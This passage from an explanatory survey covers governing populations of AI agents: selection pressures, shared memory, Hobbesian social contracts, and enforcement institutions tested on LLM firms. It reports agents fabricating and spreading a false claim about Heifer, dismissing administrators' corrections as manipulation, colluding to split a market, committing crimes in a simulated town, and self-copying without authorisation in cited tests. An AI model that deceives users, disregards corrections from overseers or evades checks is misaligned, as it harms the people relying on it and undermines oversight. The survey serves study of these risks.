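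*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies this equation to economic institutions, treating departments or whole firms as the groups. In this account, rules matter because they change the balance between the equation's two terms. Penalising agents that skip tests, for example, reduces their advantage within the team. Harré treats Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources as rules of this kind.

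Harré then adds separate terms for people and AI agents, and cross terms for how strongly the success of one correlates with the performance of the other. For example, a firm would want to know whether it promotes managers because their agents perform well. But Price's equation relates the number of copies each member leaves to that member's own trait, so the cross terms don't follow from it and would need separate evidence.

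Selection between teams also requires the teams to differ and stay separate. If both load the same shared memory, they will become alike, and the clients will have no basis for choosing between them.

### What the AI Village passes on

In the AI Village, an agent inherits its own past through summaries that tend to omit its doubts. If a doubt has a 90% chance of surviving each summary, it has about a 35% chance of surviving ten.

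Kozobarich describes how a claim changed in a campaign's favour as agents passed it on. Agents working on global poverty built a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite refusal, which was probably automatic. The agents treated the reply as evidence that their tool was useful, and wrote into memory that all future messages should mention it. By the end of the campaign they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

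Corrections from people did not reliably fix what the agents recorded. The agents once voted out a member, Claude Code, after a technical failure made it look suspicious. An administrator explained that the fault had been real, but the agents let the vote stand, and one noted in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Any agent that reads this note will inherit the accusation without the explanation. Another time, agents spent a day looking for a document that had never existed. When the administrators told them so, they took it as an attempt to make them doubt themselves. An agent later wrote a history of the Village that presents the episode as the moment when the agents learned to trust their shared experience over official statements.

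Kozobarich's cases are observations, so they don't show how often memories go wrong. She also cites TerraLingua, a study of agents in a simulated world, where written records made information more stable only when later agents read, changed and recombined them. An operator who wants to know what its agents inherit should look at which files they load, not how many they write.

### Approving what agents remember

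Cuadros and colleagues propose that operators treat the approval of shared memories as artificial selection, the kind that breeders practise. Agents keep producing candidate memories, and something always decides which of them will shape later behaviour, even if nobody planned it. They describe four arrangements:

- The system keeps whatever agents write. This takes no effort, but false memories persist along with true ones.
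- People write principles and software enforces them. This works at scale but misses anything the principles leave out.
- Tests or measurements decide. This suits memories whose value shows up in a score, such as a faster script, and agents may end up serving the score.
- A person or committee approves each memory. This can take account of honesty and good judgement, but it is slow and depends on the approver's biases.

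Cuadros and colleagues don't rank the four, since an operator can use different ones for different memories. Human approval is worthwhile mainly for memories that all the agents will share. An agent's notes on its own role can stay private, so that a reviewer doesn't gradually become a copy of the agents it reviews. When someone corrects a shared memory, the old version stays on file, marked to show what replaced it. In the Village, that would have put the administrator's explanation next to the accusation.

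The evidence comes from one running system with 12 event records and eight approved principles. Before the approval rules existed, three false entries remained in a memory file until an audit found them. A fabrication still occurred under the rules and led to a new principle on when agents should abstain. This shows that the scheme can run and produce a readable record, but Cuadros and colleagues do not claim that it works better than the alternatives.

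The comparison with breeding is apt partly because breeders select on what they can see. Someone who approves a memory likewise sees its text, but not what a thousand agents will do after reading it.

### Does competition favour harmful agents?

The AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will produce selfish AI, because AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions and natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, answer that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too. Breeders made many dogs obedient by refusing to breed from aggressive ones, and people likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He and Friederich accept that human control does not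 guarantee safety, because an army could breed AI systems to kill.

Competition favours harmful agents only if the harmful behaviour is heritable and helps agents get copied, and whoever selects the agents fails to correct for it.

Boudry and Friederich question heredity among AI systems, arguing that developers borrow so freely from one another that lines of descent become tangled and natural selection weakens. But in the simulation by Willis and colleagues, users copied instructions from anybody and selfish ones still took over, so a trait can spread even when its descent is hard to trace.

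*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to exclude any scheming, in which the other two conditions decide the outcome. Twenty agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 each did one hard arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds, and differed only in their instructions. Every answer earned 100 units. One market fined an agent 500 units for a wrong answer, and the other charged it one unit for each token, or fragment of text, it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents did not know how the market paid and received no feedback.

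Where errors cost money, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Where text cost money, it fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes. By the end, the surviving instructions in that group included lines such as "Silence is mandatory". In a control group, where the program removed agents at random, accuracy drifted upward to 67%. The drift was too erratic to be conclusive, but it suggests that the rewording favoured careful agents and that selection overcame this tendency where text cost money.

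The harm here was only useless answers, but nobody had asked for them and no agent was selfish. They spread because they came with something that saved money. Buyers can prevent this by checking the answers, as the market that fined errors shows, but Pilgrim and colleagues point out that in many fields buyers can't or don't.

Boudry and his critics disagree mainly about how well people can correct for harm. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Both sides fear ecosystem scenarios. Müller and colleagues think breeder scenarios are risky too, because imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*,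 from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that they expect AI to be harder to breed than livestock because farmers could breed for milk or wool without making animals harder to control, whereas developers breed for intelligence, which does make AI harder to control.

Control over the reckless coding agents could fail quickly. Suppose the company catches enough of them to cancel their advantage, but one agent in a thousand is reckless in a way that the company's checks miss, and its copies inherit this trait. If such agents produce 1.5 copies per round, they make up about 5% of the population after ten rounds and 77% after twenty.

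Boudry and Friederich object to a version of this argument in which AI systems hide their selfishness from the people selecting them. They say a system that does so must already be selfish, so selection hasn't explained where the selfishness came from. This is a good objection to the claim that systems deceive their selectors, but it is weaker against the comparison with antibiotics, which requires only that some harmful variants happen to be harder to spot. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that testers can judge complex systems only by how they behave, and so may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. They also cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation, though they grant that evolution did not produce this ability.

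Developers have the least control over what agents pass on in files. A developer decides when to release a model, but agents copy each other's notes without approval, as those on the wiki did. Competition probably favours harmful agents where the harm saves time or money, buyers can't see it, and agents can pass the habit on in a file that nobody reviews. It doesn't favour them in general.

### Where a governor can step in

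Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest that regulators ask whether a system of agents contains a working evolutionary loop. Regulators would check whether agents can start new instances, whether prompts, memories and tools persist, what can alter them, what pressures determine which survive, and what the agents can reach outside the system.

An operator can control variation by restricting who may rewrite instructions and skills, and by testing each new version before anyone copies it. These controls also prevent some useful improvements, since agents often find better methods than their operators would.

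Governance can control what agents inherit by requiring approval for shared memories and keeping a record of where every file came from. Rana and Singh propose requiring developers of high-impact agents to keep such lineage records and to sign each variant so that they can revoke it later.

The people who pay largely control selection. A customer that charges for errors as well as for text changes which agents survive without modifying any of them. Because traits are correlated, the customer also has to measure things it isn't paying for. An operator could use a control group, as Pilgrim and colleagues do, by renewing a small set of agents at random. If the random group stays careful while the rest grow reckless, the operator's selection method is at fault. If both grow reckless, the fault lies in the copying.

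Of these proposals, limits on copying agents would have the most effect if they worked. Müller and colleagues want humans to have complete, central control over the reproduction of AI systems, which is impossible for any model whose weights people can already download. Rana and Singh propose narrower limits, such as a ban on agents that acquire computing power or deploy themselves without supervision. An operator could adopt these now, but nobody has yet shown how well they work.

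Revoking a bad variant may also remove an entire population. In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for text, the whole final population descended from a single founder. A lineage record would have let an operator find all of those agents, but recalling them would have left the operator with none, unless it had kept other variants in reserve.

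## The state of nature and the social contract

Customers can stop paying for reckless agents and operators can stop copying them, but neither has much control over other people's agents. Political philosophers have long asked how people would treat each other if no authority existed to settle their disputes. They call that condition the state of nature, and the agreement by which people leave it the social contract. Thomas Hobbes gave the bleakest account in *Leviathan* (1651), after years of civil war in England.

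### From equality to war, and from war to a sovereign

In the chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, Hobbes argues as follows:

1. People are roughly equal. The weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help, so nobody is strong enough to be safe.
2. Equals have equal hopes of getting what they want. Two people who want the same thing and cannot both have it become enemies.
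3. Each knows that the others may attack, so the safest course is to attack first. Hobbes's word for this distrust is "diffidence".
4. Some people also enjoy conquest for its own sake. Those who would have been content with little must then expand too, or they will be too weak to hold out.
5. Without a power that everyone fears, the result is war. By this Hobbes means a known readiness to fight, much as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days. Nobody farms or builds, because somebody else may take the proceeds.

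Fear of death and the hope of a comfortable life give people a reason to want peace, but promises alone cannot secure it. Hobbes writes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". His solution is for everyone to agree with one another to hand their right to govern themselves to one person or assembly, and to accept its acts as their own. This sovereign is strong enough to make people keep their promises. Hobbes thought its power had to be undivided and unlimited, because a dispute over its limits could restart the war.

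Scholars disagree about what drives conflict in Hobbes's state of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* sets out three readings. People may be too short-sighted to see their own interest, they may be rational but in a situation where each person's best choice leads to a bad result for all, or a few proud and spiteful people may create conflict for everyone else. With AI agents, the remedy depends on which reading is right. Developers could train short-sighted agents to look further ahead, and platforms could exclude a few spiteful ones. Neither would help if the agents were rational and their incentives led to conflict, because somebody would need to change the payoffs.

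### What a contract is for

Hobbes used the social contract to explain how order is possible among people who distrust each other. A generation later, John Locke thought the state of nature better than subjection to an absolute ruler's whims, so in his contract people hand over only limited powers. For Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the contract also turns a crowd into a people with a "general will" aimed at the common good. Grinbaum draws on Rousseau in analysing the July message board. In the twentieth century, John Rawls used a contract to justify rules. He asked which principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing their own talents or place in society.

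Rawls's social contract is hypothetical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, modern theories describe imagined people choosing rules in a specified situation. Real people have a reason to follow those rules to the extent that they share the imagined people's reasons. An experiment on AI agents can show whether they reach order by making agreements, but not whether anyone ought to accept that order.

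### Ninety boats and ten

Bariach and Law fear that developers are creating a "digital state of nature", where agents from different companies meet without shared values or reliable enforcement. They call populations of agents "unruly swarms" when the agents' interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict by aligning each agent individually. In their story of a hundred fishing boats, 90 captains turn back, some because they cannot bear to hurt the whales and others because they fear a fine.

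The story has no figures, but simple ones show what the outcome depends on. Suppose a day's fishing is worth 10 to a boat, and each boat that fishes costs every boat in the harbour 0.2, because the whales bring in tourists.

| How many of the other 99 boats fish | A boat that turns back gets | A boat that fishes gets | A boat that fishes gets, with an expected fine of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.8 | −2.2 |
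| 10 | −2 | 7.8 | −4.2 |
| All 99 | −19.8 | −10 | −22 |

Without the fine, fishing always yields 9.8 more than turning back. Yet if all the boats fish, each is 10 worse off than if all had turned back. This is the prisoner's dilemma with 100 players, and it matches the reading of Hobbes in which rational people are trapped. A fine of 60 imposed on one offender in five is enough to make turning back the better choice.

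The table doesn't show that restraint must collapse without a fine. A captain who would give up more than 9.8 to spare the whales will turn back every day, no matter how many others fish. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan held that even a few self-seekers will lead everybody to behave selfishly, but this depends on how the others respond. Suppose 90 boats turned back on the last trip. Of their captains, 40 always turn back, and the other 50 do so only if enough boats turned back the time before. If those 50 require at least 95, only 40 boats will turn back on the next trip, but if they require 80, the number will stay at 90.

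A conscience protects captains from this kind of unravelling, but agents with something like one may still become less common if operators copy whichever agents earn the most.

A harbour would be easier to govern if buyers paid a bonus of 15 to every boat that turned back, provided at least 85 did. Each captain would then do best to turn back if enough others did, and to fish otherwise. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Long (2019), in *Escaping the State of Nature*, argues that Hobbes's problem has this form. If so, captains need assurance more than punishment, and it might be enough for a harbourmaster to announce over the radio how many boats had turned back. In the original harbour, the same announcement would not make turning back any more profitable.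 The payoffs therefore determine whether agents need a sovereign or only reliable information about each other.

### Nine agents and one sovereign

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) simulated Hobbes's account of the state of nature and the social contract with nine agents running on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Each agent started with ten units of land and two of food, and ate one unit of food a day. Once a day, each agent could farm, rob another agent, offer a trade or give something away.

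An agent being robbed could resist, in which case the stronger agent was somewhat more likely to win, or it could concede and permanently become the robber's subordinate. A subordinate could not refuse its superior anything, and the superior was supposed to protect it in return. If the superior later conceded to another agent, all its subordinates came under that agent too.

In each of four runs with the standard settings, every agent ended up under a single sovereign. In the run that Dai and colleagues describe in most detail, robbery at first made up more than 60% of actions, and the sovereign emerged by day 21. Across 85 runs with various settings, robbery fell from 39.1% of actions before there was a sovereign to 3.7% afterwards. Farming rose from 47.7% to 73.7%, and offers to trade rose from 13.2% to 22.8%. Agents accepted only about three offers in ten, and none ever gave anything away.

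Some settings mattered a great deal:

- **Memory:** agents normally remembered their last 30 events. When they remembered only one, a sovereign took over 90 days to emerge on average, and sometimes none did.
- **Change of rank:** when agents lost their memories on becoming a superior or a subordinate, a sovereign took 36 days to emerge, compared with 21.
- **Predictability:** when Dai and colleagues restricted the model to its likeliest replies, agents did nothing but rob and resist. With the loosest setting, some chose actions that did not exist, such as "party".
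- **Numbers:** groups of five or 15 behaved much like groups of nine.

### A test of Hobbes or a performance of him?

GPT-3.5's training data almost certainly included *Leviathan* and much commentary on it, so the agents may have been repeating a familiar story. Barrie and Törnberg raised the same objection to the naming game. But the instructions are a more direct explanation. They described each agent as self-centred, unrestrained by ethics and more concerned with glory than survival, but otherwise wanting to live in peace and avoid a violent death. They suggested robbery as a way to get food at the start, and advised conceding only after many defeats by the same agent. This last instruction helps explain why agents that could not remember their defeats seldom conceded.

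Under the rules, each concession by an independent agent permanently reduced the number of independent agents by one, so eight concessions were bound to leave a single sovereign. Much of the later peace also followed from the rules, since a subordinate could not rob or resist its superior. The sovereign had little of Hobbes's "sword", because punishment was not among the four actions and the sovereign could retaliate only by robbing the offender.

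Food was not very scarce either, so the agents had little need to rob each other to survive. Farming gave an agent food equal to its land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. Ten units of land therefore produced five units of food on an average day, five times what the agent ate.

The agents' behaviour resembles only one of Hobbes's routes to a commonwealth. In *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, he distinguishes people who choose a sovereign because they fear each other from people who submit to the person they fear. The agents submitted to whoever was robbing them. Hobbes considered both kinds of submission binding, but he held that the duty to obey ends when the protection does, whereas these agents could never leave. Long had earlier modelled the other route with simple learning programs, which set up a sovereign by majority vote. The sovereign changed their rewards and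 they learned to cooperate, but it was part of the design there too.

In the simulation by Dai and colleagues, more predictable agents fought more and were slower to accept a sovereign. This finding is harder to attribute to the simulation's design. It counts against Hobbes because the paper treats predictability as a stand-in for reason, which he thought would lead people towards peace.

Dai and colleagues call the result "structurally Hobbesian" and do not claim to have reproduced Hobbes's psychology. The experiment mostly shows that a language model can act out Hobbes's account. A real test of whether agents themselves tend to submit to one ruler would leave his psychology out of the instructions, let subordinates leave, and allow equals to make pacts.

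### Do real agents meet Hobbes's premises?

Copies of one model with the same budget are about as equal as any two parties could be, but agents running on different models are not. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. In some runs, each employee had an even chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. Employees with the stronger model sold for more and bought for less. In two simulated runs, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker. An operator whose agent regularly gets the better deal has less reason to want a sovereign than Hobbes's strongest man, who still has to fear the weakest.

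Fear of death fits agents even less well, because an operator can copy an agent, stop it and later restore it. Some of the July agents ran tests that they expected to end their own runs. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, points out that these agents did not copy their weights or try to obtain other computers to run on, as they might have if they had been trying to survive.

But an agent needs to keep running to finish its task, so it may act as if it feared being stopped. Many of the July volunteers believed they had already failed. A sovereign that threatened to stop agents might therefore deter only those that still hoped to succeed.

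The premise that there is no common power fails most clearly. Agents have operators who can normally stop them, and Hyperdimensional observes that someone could ultimately have cut the power to the July agents. It calls them rogue but "not truly sovereign", though it expects some later agents to run in too many places for anyone to switch off. Until then, agents that share an operator are not in a state of nature, even if the operator governs them badly.

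The operators of AI agents may be closer to a state of nature than the agents themselves. Hobbes wrote that kings face each other like gladiators with weapons pointed, because nobody rules over them. Firms in one country share courts, but those courts work more slowly than agents act. Baronchelli thinks a single sovereign over all agents is unlikely. He expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between the platforms.

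Hobbes also asked why bees and ants manage without a sovereign. He answered, among other things, that they don't compete for honour, that what is good for each is good for all, and that they have no language with which to make evil look good. A team of copies working for one operator resembles the bees in the first two respects, but the copies do have language. The July agents talked each other into a false belief about how the grader worked, and no threat of punishment would have corrected it. Hobbes's theory better suits agents with different owners, because their owners' interests conflict.

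### Whose consent would count?

The parties to a social contract for AI agents could be the agents, their operators, or the citizens who have to live with the agents.

Agents could agree to respect each other's HOLD signals and to let one of them settle disputes. This might well produce order, but their consent probably could not justify anything. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, Hobbes distinguishes the "actor", who speaks or acts for someone else, from the "author", to whom those words and actions belong. An agreement binds the author only as far as the actor had authority to make it. Hobbes adds that inanimate things cannot be authors, so the overseer of a bridge gets authority from the bridge's owner.

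On this view, an agent's promise binds its operator if the operator authorised it to make such promises. The July agent that promised to "obey collective" had no such authority, so its promise did not bind OpenAI. Another difficulty is that a developer could train agents to accept almost any terms. Their acceptance would then not be evidence that the terms were fair, even if agents have interests of their own.

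Operators are people or organisations, so they can be authors in Hobbes's sense, and courts can hold them to what they sign. They could agree on which way their vehicles move for an ambulance, or who pays when two agents damage the same file. Their consent can justify how they share such costs among themselves, but not costs that fall on outsiders, such as buyers who pay more because every seller is content with agents that keep prices high.

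Operators' consent may also be weak. Hobbes required very little consent, arguing in a passage from *Leviathan* reproduced in Pomona College's *Commonwealth by acquisition* that a person who never agreed to the sovereign must still submit or remain in the state of war. A small firm faces a milder version of that choice when it must accept a large platform's terms or lose access to the platform's customers. David Hume objected in 1748 that people do not consent to a government merely by staying in its country. He wrote that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep has not consented to the captain's rule just because he doesn't jump into the sea.

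Baronchelli points out that even willing consent leaves a gap. A person who authorises an agent to bargain also authorises each of its bargains, but thousands of bargains together produce going prices and standard terms that nobody authorised, and later agents have to work within them. People may also not notice that they are losing out. In Anthropic's market, people with the weaker agent rated their deals almost exactly as fair as those with the stronger one did.

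*Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) proposes a social contract whose parties are the people affected by its terms. Rahwan starts from the "human in the loop", a person who supervises a machine, corrects its mistakes and answers for the harm it does. This works when everybody agrees on the goal, as with a pilot watching over an autopilot. It isn't enough for a system that affects a whole society, because people disagree about which values it should serve and who should bear the burdens. Rahwan summarises his proposal as a human in the loop plus a social contract. Citizens would decide, for instance, how much risk driverless cars may shift from passengers to pedestrians, and then monitor whether the cars complied.

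Rahwan lists three obstacles. Lawyers and ethicists often can't state their expectations in a form that engineers can use, harms to third parties are hard to measure, and it is hard to verify that an algorithm does what people agreed it should do. A public survey that he and his colleagues built had collected over 30 million decisions about what a driverless car should do in a moral dilemma. These answers are useful evidence of what people want, but people don't consent to a rule by answering a survey, and the respondents may not resemble the pedestrians whom the rule would affect.

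Populations of agents add a problem that Rahwan's proposal was not designed for. A carmaker can adjust how its cars trade one person's risk against another's, but when thousands of agents from different firms deal with each other, the terms emerge without anyone programming them. Citizens would have to agree on what each agent may do and on who may examine and correct those terms.

Rawls's veil gives one way to think about what they would accept. People who didn't know whether they would have a strong agent, a weak one or none would probably want to know which model the other side was using, and to have somebody to complain to about a bad deal. They might still disagree about whether to ban stronger agents, since some would accept a more unequal market if it left most people better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such disagreement as a general difficulty with imagined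 contracts. The more closely the people behind the veil resemble real ones, the less likely they are to agree on a single set of rules.

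## Institutions that reward and punish agents

People can complain about a bad deal only if somebody hears complaints, decides them and enforces the decisions. An institution is a lasting arrangement of roles and rules that does this, no matter who fills the roles. In 1990 the economic historian Douglass North defined institutions more broadly, as the rules of the game in a society, or the constraints that people devise to shape how they deal with each other. His definition covers unwritten customs as well as laws, but not the players, such as firms and political parties. Researchers who propose institutions for AI agents mostly mean written rules that a program can apply, with penalties for breaking them and sometimes rewards for keeping them.

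### A grammar of rules

The political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom proposed a grammar for rules in 1995, in which a complete rule has five parts. The table illustrates each part using the example of the file that several coding agents want to edit.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Who has to follow the rule | An agent that holds a shared file |
| Deontic | Whether they may, must or must not act | must |
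| Aim | What the action is | release it |
| Condition | When or where the rule applies | within ten minutes of opening it, |
| Or else | What follows a breach | or else lose access for the day. |

The sentence states a norm if it has no "or else", and only describes a strategy that the agents share if it has no "must" either. Crawford and Ostrom counted a written threat as an "or else" only if other rules or norms made somebody responsible for watching the agents and for imposing the penalty.

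Pierucci and colleagues, whose framework is called Institutional AI, use this grammar to explain what they think training and prompting lack. A developer can teach a model that it must not fix prices, but once the model is in use, it faces no penalty for doing so. The developer has given it a norm, and Pierucci and colleagues want to add the penalty, which is the "or else" in the grammar.

Rules for software agents are older than language models. In 1995 the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed artificial "social laws", which, like traffic laws, are fixed in advance to rule out bad outcomes while leaving each agent free to make its own plans. In electronic institutions, which followed around 2000, designers specified the roles agents could take, the messages each role could send and the order of events. An auction, for example, might let only registered buyers bid,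 and only while a lot was open. A tool called ISLANDER let designers draw up such rules, and a program called AMELI applied them while the agents ran. Some rules made a forbidden act impossible, while others allowed it but set a penalty.

### Markets designed for agents

Two proposals from Google DeepMind would apply such rules to whole economies. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with each other a "sandbox economy". Its permeability is how much it and the human economy affect each other. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, unless people intervene, a large and highly permeable agent economy will arise by accident, and a crash among agents could then spread to the human economy.

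Tomašev and colleagues also want to stop people with stronger agents from always getting the better deal. Following the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, they suggest giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing time. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if no user would rather have another's purchases and leftover currency. They concede that equal budgets don't make agents equally good at bidding.

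Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, start from the possibility that human-level general ability will first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than in one system. They propose four layers of defence: market design, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Every agent would have an unforgeable identity linked to a verified legal owner. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found it had acted maliciously or negligently. Agents would also pay for harm they cause others. For instance, an agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a higher fee for each entry.

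Many parts of these designs don't exist yet. Institutional AI is narrower, but its designers have built and tested a version.

### How Institutional AI works

The system that Pierucci and colleagues built has five parts:

1. **Manifest:** before the agents start, the designer publishes a file that lists the rules, the penalties and the ways to regain good standing. Nobody can change it during a run.
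2. **Governance graph:** the manifest contains a map of the standings an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. In the experiment, a firm could go from Active to Warning, then to Fined, then to Suspended.
3. **Oracle:** a program compares public evidence, such as how much each firm has produced, with the rules. It opens a case when the evidence crosses a threshold.
4. **Controller:** another program checks that the graph permits the move the case calls for, then changes the agent's standing and applies the penalty. It cannot invent a penalty of its own.
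5. **Log:** the controller records each case, its evidence and the outcome in a file that allows additions but no deletions. Each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the manifest, so an auditor can tell which rules applied.

Mathematically, the graph is a function δ that maps an agent's current standing and a signal about its behaviour to its next standing. For example, δ(Warning, continued violation) = Fined.

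The graph also has routes back to Active. Warnings expire, and a fined firm can earn credits towards a lower fine by behaving well for two rounds, so it still has a reason to reform. The oracle in the experiment used fixed formulas rather than a language model, so no firm could change its decisions by arguing.

### When a fine deters

The penalties are supposed to make violations unprofitable. If an agent gains *G* from a violation, the institution detects it with probability *p* and the sanction costs the agent *S*, a self-interested agent will comply if

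*pS* > *G*

In the first paper on Institutional AI, the sanction only has to exceed the gain from a violation. This condition leaves out *p*, the probability of detection, so it is enough only if the institution detects every violation.

Suppose an agent gains 20 from a violation, keeps it even if caught, and faces a fine of 50. If the institution detects 30% of violations, the expected fine is 15, so the agent still comes out 5 ahead on average. Detection must exceed 40% (20/50) for the expected fine to outweigh the gain. If the institution also took back the 20, a detection rate above about 29% (20/70) would be enough.

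A larger fine can make up for poor detection. At 10% detection, any fine above 200 would deter the agent, provided it has that much to lose. One reason to demand a deposit is to make sure it does.

### The Cournot experiment

Pierucci and colleagues tested their system on a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices depend on total output. Lin and colleagues had found in 2024 that firms run by language models divide up such a market even when they aren't told to collude and don't talk to each other.

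In the original set-up, two firms each made two products. Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival had the opposite costs. The price of a product was 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the two firms' combined output of that product.

If each firm chooses its most profitable output given the other's, it produces about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it produces 60 units, sells them at 70 and earns 1,800, while buyers get fewer units and pay more for each.

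Pierucci and colleagues measured this division of the market in two ways. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squares of the firms' shares in a product, so it is 0.5 for an even split and 1 for a monopoly. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of a firm's two outputs divided by their mean. It is 0 if the firm makes equal amounts and 1 if it makes only one product. Each measure then becomes an "excess" over its value under competition:

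excess = (observed − competitive) / competitive

With the figures above, the competitive values are about 0.54 for HHI and 0.27 for CV, so a complete division gives excesses of 0.86 and 2.67. The researchers used the two excesses to assign each run a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). An HHI excess above 0.8 or a CV excess above 1.5 is enough for tier 4.

The experiment compared three regimes. In the ungoverned regime, the firms had no rules. In the "constitutional" regime, each firm's prompt prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output. In the institutional regime, the oracle and controller enforced the manifest, and each firm received a notice of its standing every round. Three of the six model configurations paired a model with itself, and the other three paired different models. Each configuration ran 15 times under each regime, for a total of 90 runs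 per regime.

| Average over 90 runs | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Share of runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| HHI excess | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| CV excess of the more specialised firm | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |

The institution lowered the average tier in all six configurations. The written prohibition did not reliably improve it. Under the prohibition, the tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with two copies of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

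### What the two-firm market leaves open

The difference between the regimes is large, but fines may not explain all of it. The notices also included the advice to "diversify across commodities", which is more practical than any advice in the prohibition. No regime used the notices without the fines, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the penalties from the effect of the advice. The threat of penalties was seldom enough to make firms comply, since the controller issued at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs.

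A bigger problem is that the oracle monitored the same two measures that define the tiers. Firms could score well on both measures and still overcharge. Suppose each firm makes 35 units of its cheaper product and 25 of the other. The total for each product is 60, so both prices are 70, the same as if the firms had divided the market. Each firm earns 1,550, more than under competition. Yet HHI is about 0.51 and CV about 0.17, both below their competitive values, so the run would count as tier 0. The oracle had other signals, such as outputs that stay too similar, which might or might not catch this. Profits were 16% lower under the institution than in the ungoverned regime, but fines account for part of the drop, and lower profits don't show that buyers paid less.

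With only two firms, it is also fairly easy to see what each one is doing. An oracle would find this much harder in a market with many sellers, new entrants, private contracts or direct messages. But collusion might be harder to sustain in such a market too, so the result could change in either direction.

### Do institutions work whatever agents want?

Pierucci and colleagues make the strong claim that agents can keep any goals, even a preference for deception, as long as the institution makes misbehaviour unprofitable. A designer would then not need to know what goes on inside a model. They add that a designer has to check the graph only once, whereas checking how every pair of agents behaves together soon becomes unmanageable, since 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs.

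A fine that deters a single agent may not deter agents that can act as a group. Suppose every violation is detected and fined 50, so no agent would break a rule to gain 20. If one agent's violation brings 20 to each of ten agents, they can pay its fine and still have 150 to share. The right penalty therefore depends on how many agents profit from a violation, which can change as the population changes.

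A penalty doesn't deter an agent that doesn't care about what it takes away. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town of ten agents running a Grok model. The agents could work, vote and propose laws, but they could also punch, intimidate, steal and set fires. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and a proven report brought the offender an immediate penalty. Over ten runs, an agent named Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. Its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more conflict, not as a loss. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time, or one turn per agent.

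Anchor is weaker evidence than it looks, because its agents could expect to gain more from crime than they lost in penalties. By Hyland-Wood and colleagues' rough calculation, an agent gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven, so intimidation was a net loss only if it was penalized more than 38% of the time. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, which made the expected penalty about 69 points when a signed record of every action supplied the proof and about 34 when proof depended on witnesses. A purely self-interested agent would therefore have kept offending too.

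The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when proof came from the record. More certain proof may have deterred them, but their prompts also stated how certain it was, so the wording alone could have caused the difference. The study used one model, and one of the profiles prompted its agent to cause trouble.

A surer method is to make the act impossible. In runs where the town's software refused every criminal action, there were no crimes. This works whatever agents want, but only for acts that a program can recognise. Software can easily refuse a punch, but it is much harder to refuse a firm's decision to make 60 units, which does harm only if the other firm is holding back too. The list of forbidden acts must also be complete. In one run, agents that had used up a quota of intimidation turned to punching.

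### Missed violations

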